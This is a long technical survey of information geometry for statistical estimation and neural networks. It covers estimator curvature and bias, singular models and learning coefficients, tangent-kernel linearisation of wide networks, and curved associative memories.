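The observed information is now a matrix, and it must be positive in every direction of parameter space. For any one direction, its value is a linear function of the averaged data, so the condition holds on one side of a flat boundary. The region of stability is the set of points where the condition holds for every direction. Efron's motivating case was an empirical Bayes method, which estimates a prior distribution from the data.

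All of this assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family. If it doesn't, curvature matters even in very large samples. Suppose the true mean is 0.25 from the centre of a circle of radius 0.5, but the model restricts the mean to the circle. The estimated angle then has variance 16/n, four times the 4/n implied by the model's Fisher information, however large n is. Efron describes a remedy, Huber's sandwich estimator, which combines the observed information with the actual spread of the data.

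### Bias and the choice of coordinates

Maximum-likelihood estimates carry over from one coordinate system to another, so if ŵ is the estimate of w, then ŵ² is the estimate of w². But the average of ŵ² is generally not the square of the average of ŵ, so an estimator can be unbiased in one coordinate and biased in another.

The network whose two weights both equal w has slope w². With the input fixed at 1 and noise of variance 1, the average of n observations is an unbiased estimate of the slope. The estimate of w is the square root of that average. Because the square root is a concave function, this estimate is too low on average, by about 1/(8nw³). At w = 0.5 with 32 observations, the bias is about −0.03 and the standard error is about 0.18.

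Estimates of natural parameters can also be much less accurate than first-order theory predicts. In the normal family with unknown mean and variance, Amir and Ghosh calculate the exact variance of the estimate of the natural parameter −1/(2σ²). With 10 observations, it is 0.204/σ⁴, about four times the first-order value of 0.05/σ⁴. The estimate's magnitude is also 43% too large on average. The family is exponential, so the estimates of mean and variance lose no information, and the problem comes entirely from the choice of coordinate.

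The usual remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *Bias in parametric estimation* (2013) credits Cox and Snell with the formula for the leading term, which is proportional to 1/n. It also warns that correcting for further terms takes enormous effort and may bring little benefit. Other methods estimate the bias by recomputing the estimate on resampled data (the bootstrap) or with observations left out (the jackknife). *Efficient Bias Correction for Cross-section and Panel Data* (2022) proves that the corrected estimates from these methods and from the standard formulas all have the same variance up to order 1/n².

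Correcting the bias does not remove the dependence on coordinates. In the example, the slope estimate needs no correction, but the corrected weight is ŵ + 1/(8nŵ³), and its square exceeds the estimated slope by about 1/(4nŵ²). The analyst therefore has to choose which quantity's estimate should be unbiased.

### Three sources of extra variance

Once the bias is corrected, the covariance of a first-order efficient estimator has a standard expansion, which *Information Geometry and Statistical Manifold* (2014) writes as

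covariance = (1/n)·F⁻¹ + (1/(2n²))·K + terms of order 1/n³.

F is the Fisher matrix for one observation. K is a sum of three terms, each built from a square, so none of them can reduce the variance.

One term comes from the coordinates and measures how far they are from being straight in the sense of expectation parameters. Amari notes that statisticians sometimes call it the "naming curvature". A family with one parameter always has a coordinate that removes this term, but a family with several parameters has coordinates that remove it everywhere only if the family is flat under the corresponding connection.

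Another term arises because the family is not exponential, and no change of coordinates or estimator removes it. For a family with one parameter, this term is proportional to γ².

The remaining term comes from the estimator and measures the curvature of the set of datasets that give the same estimate. For maximum likelihood this set is flat in expectation parameters, so the term is zero. For minimum chi-square and similar methods the set is generally curved, which explains the additional losses that Rao calculated.

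For a regression with one parameter and normal noise, the expansion for bias-corrected maximum likelihood reduces to

n·i·variance ≈ 1 + (γ² + ½c²)/n,

where c is the parameter-effects curvature and γ equals the intrinsic curvature of Bates and Watts. The bias before correction is c/(2√n) standard errors in size. The split between bent coordinates and bent families therefore carries over directly to the accuracy of an estimate.

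The network tanh(wx), with inputs 1 and 2, has γ = 0.92 and c = 1.79 at w = 0.5. With 10 observations at each input, curvature worsens the estimator by the following amounts.

| Parameter to estimate | Parameter-effects curvature | Bias before correction, in standard errors | Extra variance from coordinates | Extra variance from the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1.79 | 0.28 | 16% | 8.5% |
| tanh w | 0.98 | 0.16 | 4.8% | 8.5% |
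| Distance along the curve of predictions | 0 | 0 | 0% | 8.5% |

In estimates of the weight w itself, the curvature of the coordinates adds about twice as much error as the curvature of the family. In estimates of tanh w, the network's prediction at x = 1, the family's curvature adds more error than the coordinates' curvature.

### A 2026 correction for several parameters

The expansion above depends on the coordinates that describe the error. In April 2026, Amir and Ghosh published a version that does not. They take the error to be the shortest path, under the Fisher metric, from the true distribution to the estimated one. The error then has a direction and a length that are the same in any coordinates. For this error they prove that

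covariance = (1/n)·F⁻¹ + (1/n²)·F⁻¹PF⁻¹ + smaller terms, with P = ½R + S + D.

R is the Ricci tensor, which sums the Riemann curvature of the Fisher metric over directions. It is zero when there is only one parameter. In the normal family with unknown mean and variance, it is −½ times the Fisher metric.

S is never negative. It comes from the second fundamental form, which measures how a surface bends away from its tangent plane. The surface here is the family of distributions, with each one represented by the square root of its density.

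D, which they call the Hellinger discrepancy, equals P − ½R − S. They calculate P separately, from the derivatives of the log-likelihood. When there is one parameter, with its coordinate chosen so that the Fisher information is 1 and the second-order distortion is zero, P is the variance of the log-likelihood's second derivative minus a quarter of the square of the log-likelihood's average third derivative.

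Because D is defined as a remainder, the split into three parts holds automatically, and the geometric parts alone do not determine the correction. For a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, R is 0, S is 3/16 and D is −3/16. These sum to zero, as they should, because the sample average has variance exactly 1/n. Statistical curvature is zero for this family, so S is a different quantity. On the circle, P equals 1/ρ², which agrees with the older theory.

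P is zero in any full exponential family whose normalising function ψ is quadratic, such as the normal distributions with known covariance and unknown mean. It can be non-zero in other exponential families.

The theorem has eleven conditions. Some are routine, such as smooth densities and finite moments of slightly more than fourth order. The most restrictive requires an estimator that makes the score exactly zero and has a bias smaller than order 1/n. Maximum likelihood makes the score zero, but its bias is usually of order 1/n, and subtracting that bias makes the score nonzero. Even the normal family with unknown mean and variance fails this condition, because the estimated standard deviation is too small on average by an amount of order 1/n.

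Open Math OS formalised the article in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but it is unclear how many practical problems meet the article's conditions. Amir and Ghosh list the effect of larger bias terms as an open question.

### How far the results reach neural networks

All these formulas use the inverse of the Fisher matrix, but for most networks that matrix has no inverse. In the two-weight network, no unbiased estimator of a exists, because any estimator has the same average under (1, 1) as under (10, 0.1), and that average cannot equal both 1 and 10. The slope does have an unbiased estimator, ordinary least squares, which attains the Cramér-Rao bound.

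This suggests applying the theory to the functions a network can compute rather than to its weights. That works wherever those functions form a smooth surface of constant dimension with non-redundant coordinates, but it fails at the points where a singular model loses dimensions.

A network can also meet the formal requirements and still need an impractical amount of data to estimate. The network tanh(wx) has positive Fisher information at every finite w, and different weights always give different predictions. But at w = 3, both predictions are almost at their limit of 1, and the Fisher information is only about 0.0001. An unbiased estimate of w with a standard error of 1 would need at least 10,000 observations at each input. The statistical curvature there is about 1, so the family's curvature loses only about one observation's worth of information, but the parameter-effects curvature is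 about 200. The ½c² term is about 20,000, and the expansion is accurate only if n is much larger than that.

The number of weights is another obstacle. Amir and Ghosh propose using the trace of F⁻¹P as a penalty in deep learning, since it controls the second term of the expected squared error in

p/n + trace(F⁻¹P)/n²,

where p is the number of weights. They limit the claim to points where the Fisher matrix has an inverse and their other conditions hold. In a network with more weights than observations, p/n already exceeds 1, and there is no reason to expect the next term of the series to be small.

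The theory applies most directly to a classifier's output layer with fixed hidden features, which is an exponential family and so has no statistical curvature. Its Fisher matrix is invertible if the features are linearly independent and one class's weights are fixed at zero to remove the redundancy in the softmax. If the classes also overlap enough for a finite estimate to exist, that estimate keeps all the information the labels contain about these weights. Training the hidden layers as well removes this guarantee.

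## What changes when different weights give the same distribution?

Most networks are singular models because many of their weight vectors give the same distribution. This redundancy changes how fast estimates improve with more data, how complex the model effectively is, and how long training takes.

### Why the map from weights to functions is many-to-one

A network with two hidden units, f(x) = a₁·tanh(w₁x) + a₂·tanh(w₂x), shows most of the causes:

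- **Swapping.** Exchanging (a₁, w₁) with (a₂, w₂) leaves the sum unchanged.
- **Duplicated units.** If w₁ = w₂, only a₁ + a₂ affects the output.
- **Zero output weight.** If a₂ = 0, the weight w₂ can take any value.
- **Rescaling.** ReLU units (though not tanh units) have the same rescaling symmetry as the two-weight network.

Swapping usually leads to a distant point, so it does not affect the Fisher matrix. Rescaling gives a continuous curve of equivalent weights, so the matrix loses rank almost everywhere. The other two causes lower the rank only at special points. With enough different inputs, the Fisher matrix of the tanh network normally has rank 4. If a₂ = 0, changing w₂ does not change the output, and the rank is 3. If w₁ = w₂, the derivatives for a₁ and a₂ are identical and those for w₁ and w₂ are proportional, so the rank is 2.

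Limited data can also reduce the rank of the Fisher matrix. Sun and Nielsen (2021), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, point out that the matrix has rank at most mN when computed from N inputs to a network with m outputs. A regression network with a million weights and ten outputs therefore has at least 500,000 null directions when the matrix is computed from 50,000 examples, although more data may remove some of them.

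### How estimates behave at a singular point

The Fisher matrix can lose rank even if every parameter value gives a different distribution. Amir and Ghosh use the example of a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean t³. Its Fisher information is zero at t = 0, and the KL divergence between the distributions at 0 and t is t⁶/2, so it grows as t⁶ near zero instead of the usual t².

The maximum-likelihood estimate of t is the cube root of the sample average. If the true t is 0, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the estimate is typically off by about n^(−1/6). Halving the error takes 64 times as much data, instead of the usual four times. However large n is, the estimate's distribution is not approximately normal. It has two peaks, one on each side of zero, and its density at the true value is zero.

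Amir and Ghosh prove a related result for a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameters after seeing data, with the log-likelihood replaced by its average. If the divergence's lowest-order term has power 2k in the direction where it grows most slowly, the posterior covariance shrinks as n^(−1/k). This gives n^(−1/3) in the example, compared with 1/n for a regular model. The proof requires coordinates in which the divergence is a sum of even powers, one for each coordinate. This excludes the two-weight network f = abx, whose equivalent weights form curves.

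### The learning coefficient

Statisticians often compare models by their marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over a prior distribution on the parameters. In a regular model with d parameters, the weights that fit n observations well occupy a region whose width shrinks as 1/√n in every direction. The region's volume therefore shrinks as n^(−d/2), which adds a penalty of (d/2)·log n to the negative log marginal likelihood. The Bayesian information criterion uses this penalty.

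In a singular model the volume shrinks more slowly. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, set out the correction from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which replaces d/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient. If K is the KL divergence from the true distribution, the volume of weights with K below a small ε is proportional to

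ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The whole number m is called the multiplicity. It reduces the penalty from λ·log n to λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n.

Watanabe's result for generalisation follows from the penalty. The probability a Bayesian assigns to observation n + 1, given the first n, is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. The average excess loss on that observation is therefore the increase in the penalty, λ·log(n + 1) − λ·log n, which is about λ/n, or d/(2n) for a regular model.

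The result assumes independent observations, a true distribution inside the model family, and a log-likelihood that is an analytic function of the weights. It also describes predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas ordinary training produces a single weight vector.

### The two-weight network with true slope zero

If the true slope is 0, the divergence of the two-weight network is K = a²b²/2. K is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. It is below ε where |ab| is less than c = √(2ε). This region covers a fraction c·(1 + log(1/c)) of the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. For small ε this fraction is proportional to √ε·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

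A regular two-parameter model with K = (a² + b²)/2 has λ = 1. At ε = 0.005, the region where the divergence K is below ε covers 33% of the square for the two-weight network and 0.8% for the regular model. When ε is 100 times smaller, the region covers 5.6% for the two-weight network and 0.008% for the regular model.

If the true slope is not zero, the two-weight network still has λ = 1/2, but with multiplicity 1, as in a regular model with one parameter.

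The dimension of the function space does not always determine λ, however. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this dimension as a more precise measure of expressivity than the number of parameters. The network a·tanh(bx) has a two-dimensional function space, and λ = 1 if the true function is a non-zero member of the family. If the true function is zero, K is again proportional to a²b² near the origin and λ = 1/2, so the network is simpler as measured by λ.

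### Measuring the learning coefficient

Exact values of λ are known only for special models, so researchers usually estimate a local version by sampling around a trained weight vector w*. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes the common approach. It draws weights near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where L is the training loss and β = 1/log n. The estimate is then

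λ̂ = nβ · (average sampled loss − loss at w*).

In a quadratic bowl, each direction contributes 1/2 to this quantity, which gives d/2. Directions in which the loss rises more slowly contribute less.

According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the estimate has a bias proportional to 1/log(nβ). A larger nβ reduces the bias but makes the sampler move less, which adds variance. A smaller nβ may let the sampler move into another basin. The paper's remedy is to sample at several values of β and extrapolate.

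This bias can shrink very slowly as nβ grows. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated what a perfect sampler would return for K = u²v², which has the same λ and multiplicity as the two-weight network. At nβ = 10,000, the result is 0.43 instead of 0.5. By Cai's formula, getting to 0.49 would take an nβ of around 10⁴¹.

Noise from computing the loss on small batches of data causes larger errors. In the same example, Cai replaced the reference loss with the lowest noisy loss found during sampling, and the estimate rose to about 11. Cai then trained five networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After 100 epochs (passes through the data), the standard formula gave an average of 373, the lowest-loss reference gave 91, and a noise-corrected method based on the variance of the loss gave 228. After one epoch, the standard formula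 gave −3,161 because the weights were not yet at a minimum, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative. Cai treats all these values as measurements at a chosen scale, not as estimates of λ.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues tested the sampling method against exact values of λ, which their algorithm computes for two-parameter models whose divergence behaves like a polynomial. They applied the algorithm to networks that reuse one 2×2 weight matrix at every layer and raise each hidden value to a fixed power. The table gives the results for squared activations at the point where both parameters are zero.

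| Layers | Exact λ | Sampled estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The exact value falls with depth, so by this measure the deeper networks are simpler. The estimates are always too low, but they put the five depths in the right order. They can still put different activations in the wrong order. For two layers, the exact value is 0.188 with cubed activations and 0.150 with fourth powers, but the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093. The researchers used only one setting of the sampler, and tuning might reduce these errors.

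Estimates of λ are harder to check in larger networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on deep linear networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. These networks have no activation functions, and their λ is known. Samplers that adapt their step size to each weight were more accurate and less sensitive to the chosen step size. This supports using them, but trained non-linear networks have no known λ to compare the estimates with.

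### Plateaus near duplicated units

Singular points also slow down training. Suppose the tanh network is learning a target that needs both units, but it has reached the best fit that one unit can give, a·tanh(wx). The two-unit network computes this function wherever w₁ = w₂ = w and a₁ + a₂ = a. These points form a line, and the gradient is zero all along it.

If the two hidden weights move apart by a small distance δ while a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ stays fixed, the loss changes by about

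H·a₁a₂δ²/(2a).

H is the average, over the data, of the residual times the second derivative of tanh(wx) with respect to w. H is constant along the line, so the sign of the change depends on whether a₁ and a₂ have the same sign. If H/a is positive, the two units move together when their output weights have the same sign and move apart when the signs are opposite. If H/a is negative, the reverse holds. The line therefore has attracting and repelling stretches, which meet where one output weight is zero.

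Near an attracting stretch, the units become almost identical and the loss barely changes. The output weights still drift towards the repelling stretch, but more and more slowly, because the force on them is proportional to δ², which is shrinking. Training can stay there for a long time, until the drift or the noise in the gradients carries the weights far enough for the units to separate.

Amari explains plateaus by this mechanism. As Sun and Nielsen summarise it, Amari and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent in an elementary singular network is attracted to such a region, lingers there and then escapes through the repelling part. They also found that interactions between units cancel these attractors in large networks, so the mechanism explains plateaus better in small networks than in large ones.

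Duplicated units also slow training when the target needs only one unit, so that the singular point is a correct answer. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics under Relative Reparameterization of Singular Models* (Esser and Nielsen, 2026) analyses this case for a two-unit network. If the gap between the hidden weights is ε, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − cε², for some constant c. The gap therefore closes ever more slowly, and reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many steps.

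Esser and Nielsen also state that gradient descent keeps a steady rate if it uses one unit's weights and the differences between the units as coordinates. This is doubtful, because the change of coordinates is linear with fixed coefficients and so cannot restore the rank of the Hessian. The loss still rises only as the fourth power of the difference between the units.

The evidence is also inconsistent for natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Amari and colleagues found that it avoids the slowdown, but under Esser and Nielsen's theorem for mixtures of two normal distributions, its convergence rate in the original coordinates also degrades as the two means merge.

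### Keeping the null directions

Sun and Nielsen keep all the weights and use a geometry in which some directions have zero length, as the paths of light rays do in general relativity. At each weight vector, they separate these directions, which are the null directions of the Fisher matrix, from the rest. The local dimensionality is the number of remaining directions, which equals the rank of the matrix and can vary from point to point.

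They use this to explain why networks with huge numbers of weights can still be simple. Occam's razor prefers the simplest explanation that fits, and one way to measure simplicity is the length of the shortest code for the data. They derive an approximate code length using a prior that combines a bell curve of width s with the Fisher matrix. If that matrix is roughly constant over the relevant region, their terms add up, apart from a remainder that they drop, to

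−log p(data | fitted weights) + ½ Σ log(1 + N·s²·e).

The sum runs over the eigenvalues e of the Fisher matrix computed from the N observations. With N = 10,000 and s = 1, a direction with eigenvalue 1 adds 4.6 to the code length, one with eigenvalue 0.0001 adds 0.35, and a null direction adds nothing. A network with many near-zero eigenvalues can therefore have a short code even if it has many parameters.

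Null directions add nothing to a model's complexity, but they do not make it simpler, because the full sum above is never negative. Sun and Nielsen describe a "negative complexity", which makes a model simpler as it gains parameters. Their simplified formula becomes very negative for wide networks only because they drop some terms and approximate the logarithm.

The derivation also assumes the loss is quadratic near the fitted weights. For the two-weight network with true slope 0, the formula gives the correct leading penalty of ½·log N at the weights (1, 0). At (0, 0) the Fisher matrix is zero, so the formula gives no penalty, but the correct penalty is ½·log N − log log N. The formula also gives no penalty for the normal distribution with mean t³ at t = 0, where the correct penalty is (1/6)·log N.

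The method also assumes that one rotation of the weights separates null directions from the others around the fitted point. Sun and Nielsen acknowledge that such coordinates may not exist. They present the formula as a theoretical justification, not a practical tool for choosing models, and note that the link between code length and generalisation is unclear.

### Merging equivalent weights

The alternative is to treat all equivalent weight vectors as a single point, which gives a space called a quotient. Dong and Cheng do this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, counting weights as equivalent if they differ only by swaps and rescalings of hidden units. They prove that, on a suitable set of regular weights, the quotient is a smooth surface on which nearby points always represent different functions. The network's outputs on the training data then define a metric with no null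 directions.

The Hessian of the loss on this quotient surface excludes the flat directions that come from rescaling. If this Hessian is positive in every direction at a minimum, the loss rises around that minimum except along equivalent weights. For the two-weight network with positive weights, the quotient is the set of positive slopes.

The restrictions are substantial. The activation must be homogeneous: multiplying its input by a positive number must multiply its output by a fixed power of that number. This allows ReLU but not tanh. The regular set also excludes, by definition, any point with null directions other than those due to rescaling. In general, this rules out points with duplicated units or units with zero output weight, where the plateaus occur. When the true slope is 0, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all compute the same function, but no rescaling turns one into another.

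A network with d inputs and h hidden units has h·d degrees of freedom left after rescaling, so the metric needs at least h·d training examples. Heavily overparameterised networks are trained on fewer.

Dong and Cheng's theorem also doesn't cover their main example, a network with squared activations, once it has two or more hidden units. The network's output depends on the weights only through a symmetric matrix. With two inputs and two units, removing the rescalings leaves four degrees of freedom in the weights, but the matrix has only three. Dong and Cheng avoid the problem in this case by working with the matrix directly.

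For the excluded points, they prove that the weight space divides into finitely many smooth pieces on which the rank is constant, if polynomial equations and inequalities can describe the activation. They do not define a curvature where the pieces meet.

Merging every set of equivalent weights would not always give a smooth space. Marchetti and colleagues describe the functions of a linear network as matrices of limited rank. For a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, these are the 2×2 matrices whose determinant is zero. They form a three-dimensional cone with its tip at the zero matrix, and no choice of coordinates makes the tip smooth.

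## What happens when a network is made nearly linear, or bent on purpose?

A model that is linear in its weights avoids many of these complications. In regression, its predictions form a flat surface, and its Fisher matrix is the same at every weight vector. Some very wide networks come close to this, which makes them easier to analyse but less able to learn. Some researchers have deliberately added curvature to a different object, the distribution over the states of a memory network.

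### The tangent kernel

For small enough moves of its weights, any smooth network is nearly linear. The linearised network around the starting weights θ₀ is

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It is linear in θ but usually still non-linear in x.

The tangent kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs, K(x, z) = ∇f(x)·∇f(z). It measures how much training on one input changes the output at another. If the loss is half the squared error, a small gradient step on the example (z, y) changes the output at x by ηK(x, z)(y − f(z)), where η is the learning rate. For the two-weight network, K(x, z) = (a² + b²)xz, which is 2xz at weights (1, 1) and 100.01xz at (10, 0.1). The network computes the same function at both settings, but its output responds about fifty times as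 strongly to training at the second.

In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) prove that a network's tangent kernel is constant if and only if the network is linear in its weights. They then ask why this happens in wide networks.

### Why wide networks become linear

Take a network with one input and m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢ·tanh(wᵢx).

The output weights vᵢ stay fixed at 1 or −1, and the hidden weights wᵢ start as draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor 1/√m keeps the output at a moderate size at any width.

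1. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢ·x·tanh′(wᵢx)/√m. The squared length of the gradient adds up m terms of order 1/m, so it does not shrink with width. For x = 1 it is about 0.46.
2. Each hidden weight affects only its own unit, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. Its spectral norm (the largest eigenvalue in absolute value) is its largest entry, which is at most 0.77x²/√m because tanh″ never exceeds 0.77 in size.
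3. By Taylor's theorem, if the weights move a distance R, the output differs from the linearised prediction by at most half of R² times that norm. For x = 1 and R = 1, this is 0.04 at width 100 and 0.004 at width 10,000.

The gradient's length therefore combines contributions from all the units, while the spectral norm depends only on the largest one. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks with smooth activations, random normal starting weights and a linear output layer. Within any fixed distance of the starting weights, the spectral norm is very likely to be of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

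In a network of width m, each weight moves by only about 1/√m during training, but the weight vector as a whole moves a distance that does not shrink with m. The common explanation for near-linearity, that the weights of a wide network barely move, is therefore true only of individual weights. The output can change by at most the distance the vector moves times the largest gradient norm along the way, so if that norm stays bounded as the network widens, a given change in output always needs at least a fixed distance.

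A widened version of the two-weight network, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢbᵢx, shows both effects exactly. For x = 1, its second-derivative matrix has spectral norm 1/√m, and the squared length of its gradient, the kernel K, starts at about 2. Suppose K starts at exactly 2, the slope s starts at 0, and gradient descent with tiny steps raises s to 1. K² − 4s²/m stays constant, so K ends at √(4 + 4/m). It rises by 41% at width 1, by 0.5% at width 100 and by 0.005% at width 10,000. In wide networks, the weights travel a total distance of about 0.7 regardless of width. Networks of every width can produce any slope, so width flattens only the coordinates here and leaves the model family unchanged.

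In 2019, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach described another route to near-linearity, called lazy training. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant lets tiny weight changes fit the data, provided the output starts at zero. Liu and colleagues stress that ordinary wide networks become nearly linear by a different mechanism, because their outputs don't start at zero and their weights do move a fixed distance. Many papers now use "lazy" for any training in which the kernel stays nearly constant, and "rich" or "feature-learning" for training in which it changes.

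### Where the result fails

Widening a network does not make it nearly linear if a non-linear function φ transforms its final output. The second derivatives of φ(f) include the term φ″(f)·∇f∇fᵀ, whose size depends on the squared length of the gradient and so doesn't shrink as width grows. Liu and colleagues trained networks with widths from 30 to 1,000,000. As width grew, the tangent kernel of the network with a linear output became nearly constant during training, but the kernels of networks with a softmax or another non-linear output still changed substantially.

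The scores of a very wide softmax classifier can become nearly linear in the weights, which leaves the classifier with almost no statistical curvature even though its probabilities remain nonlinear in the weights.

A narrow layer between wide ones also prevents linearity, because many later units depend on each of its few values. Liu and colleagues tested this with a layer of 3 to 1,000 units between layers of 10,000. The change in the kernel was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the middle layer's width.

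### What linearity buys and what it costs

If the kernel is constant, the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, the vector r of residuals on the training data follows dr/dt = −K·r, where K is now the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The error along each eigenvector of K shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, so the training loss goes to zero if all the eigenvalues are positive.

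The trained network also has an explicit formula,

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·(y − f₀(X)),

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels and f₀ for the network before training. This is kernel regression, a standard method that predicts by weighting the training examples according to their similarity to the new input. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) derives the corresponding equation for classification, with a penalty that pulls the network towards its starting point.

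Linearity is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges exponentially for sufficiently wide networks with a non-linear output φ, if the slope of φ stays away from zero. The kernel changes during training, but its smallest eigenvalue stays positive.

The drawback is that a linearised network cannot learn new features. It only combines the entries of ∇f(x, θ₀), which the random starting weights determine before the network sees any data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that in the rich regime the kernel instead changes towards the target function. This can greatly reduce the data needed when the initial kernel suits the task badly.

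The regime depends on the starting scale, the learning rate and the width. If we replace the factor 1/√m with 1/m in the widened two-weight network and raise the learning rate in proportion to m, the kernel rises by 41% at every width. Theorists call this scaling the mean-field parameterisation. Both versions can compute the same functions, so the difference comes from the coordinates and the starting point.

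Depth has a similar effect. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) studies residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running total, and multiplies each block's output by L^−α, where L is the depth. With α = 1/2, training approaches the linearised regime at a rate of 1/√L. With α = 1, the network keeps learning features stably, and this setting gave the best overall loss in a test on a small language model with only one random seed.

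### How real networks compare with their linear versions

Simple networks approach the linear limit as they get wider. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) compared trained networks with their linearised solutions and found that the gap shrank with width on every dataset tested. But Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, found a large gap even at width 10,000. On a simulated regression task, their networks with one and two hidden layers had average errors of 0.207 and 0.192, against 0.063 for the tangent kernels that include bias terms. This is weak evidence against the theory, because they generated the data from a tangent kernel, which favours kernel methods. They also stopped training after 3,000 or 6,000 epochs, while the theorem assumes unlimited training time.

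On natural data, the real network usually does better than its linearised version. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the network's test performance improved significantly faster with more data than that of its kernel at initialisation, so the gap between them grows with the dataset. Computing the kernel after training on a fixed number of samples did not close the gap. However, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found tasks on which the linear version does better, mostly because changes in the kernel lead the network to overfit.

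Researchers disagree about when the kernel stops changing. Vyas and colleagues found that it changed throughout most of training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports, from measurements on only ten training examples, that a vision transformer's kernel settled within the first 50 to 200 of 800 epochs. Even that kernel changed sharply at first, so a linearisation around the starting weights would not describe the trained network.

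Language models also leave the linear regime in pretraining. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that after 5,000 steps the weights and hidden states were far from their starting values. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified form of attention. It warns that several methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples assume a nearly constant kernel.

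Linearisation should work better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because fine-tuning starts from useful weights and changes them less. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors between 0.0007 and 0.018 for four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on two simple tasks.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, with a penalty on the distance from its pretrained weights. On a task of classifying reviews as positive or negative, a moderate penalty reduced the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version from 0.54 to 0.43, while accuracy barely changed (91.6% without the penalty and 91.2% with it). A strong penalty reduced the divergence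 to 0.32 but cut accuracy to 89.3%. For comparison, the divergence from a certain yes-or-no answer to a coin toss is 0.69, so even with the penalty the two models make noticeably different predictions.

Linearity can also be useful in itself. In a linear model, adding the weight changes from fine-tuning on two tasks exactly adds their effects on the output. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the linearised model improved accuracy on combined tasks by up to 5.8 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that networks which learn features more strongly forget more of their earlier training when the data change.

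### Memory networks with added curvature

In *Explosive neural networks via higher-order interactions in curved statistical manifolds*, Aguilera, Morales and colleagues (2025) add curvature to associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and settle into a stored pattern when started near it. This curvature belongs to the family of probability distributions over the neurons' states and is unrelated to the curvature of a training loss with respect to the weights. A simple rule computes the connection weights directly from the stored patterns, so there is no gradient descent and no training loss with flat or sharp minima.

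Each of N neurons is either 1 or −1, and an energy E(x) is low when the state x matches a stored pattern. In the classical network, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−βE(x)), where a larger β (the inverse temperature) means less randomness. This distribution follows from the maximum-entropy principle, which selects the distribution with the largest Shannon entropy among those that match given averages. Aguilera and colleagues maximise the Rényi entropy instead,

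H_γ = −(1/γ)·log Σ p(x)^(1+γ),

which leads to probabilities proportional to

[1 − γβE(x)]^(1/γ),

with negative brackets set to zero. The deformation parameter γ controls the curvature. As γ approaches 0, the model becomes the classical one, an exponential family.

The logarithm of this expression is a series in powers of E, −βE − γβ²E²/2 − …. The energy contains products of two neurons, so its square contains products of up to four, and later terms contain more. The single extra parameter γ therefore adds interactions of every order, without a separate weight for each group of neurons.

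The slope of the log-probability with respect to energy acts as an effective inverse temperature,

β′ = β/(1 − γβE).

If γ is negative, β′ rises as the energy falls. The network therefore becomes less random as it approaches a memory, which lowers the energy further and raises β′ again. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method, also reduces randomness over time, but it follows a schedule chosen in advance, whereas here the rate depends on the network's state. A positive γ has the opposite effect and slows retrieval.

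For a large network with one stored pattern, let m be the average overlap between the state and the pattern, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). With the connection strength set to 1 and γ rescaled as γ′ = γNβ, the overlap satisfies

m = tanh(β′m), with β′ = β/(1 + γ′m²/2).

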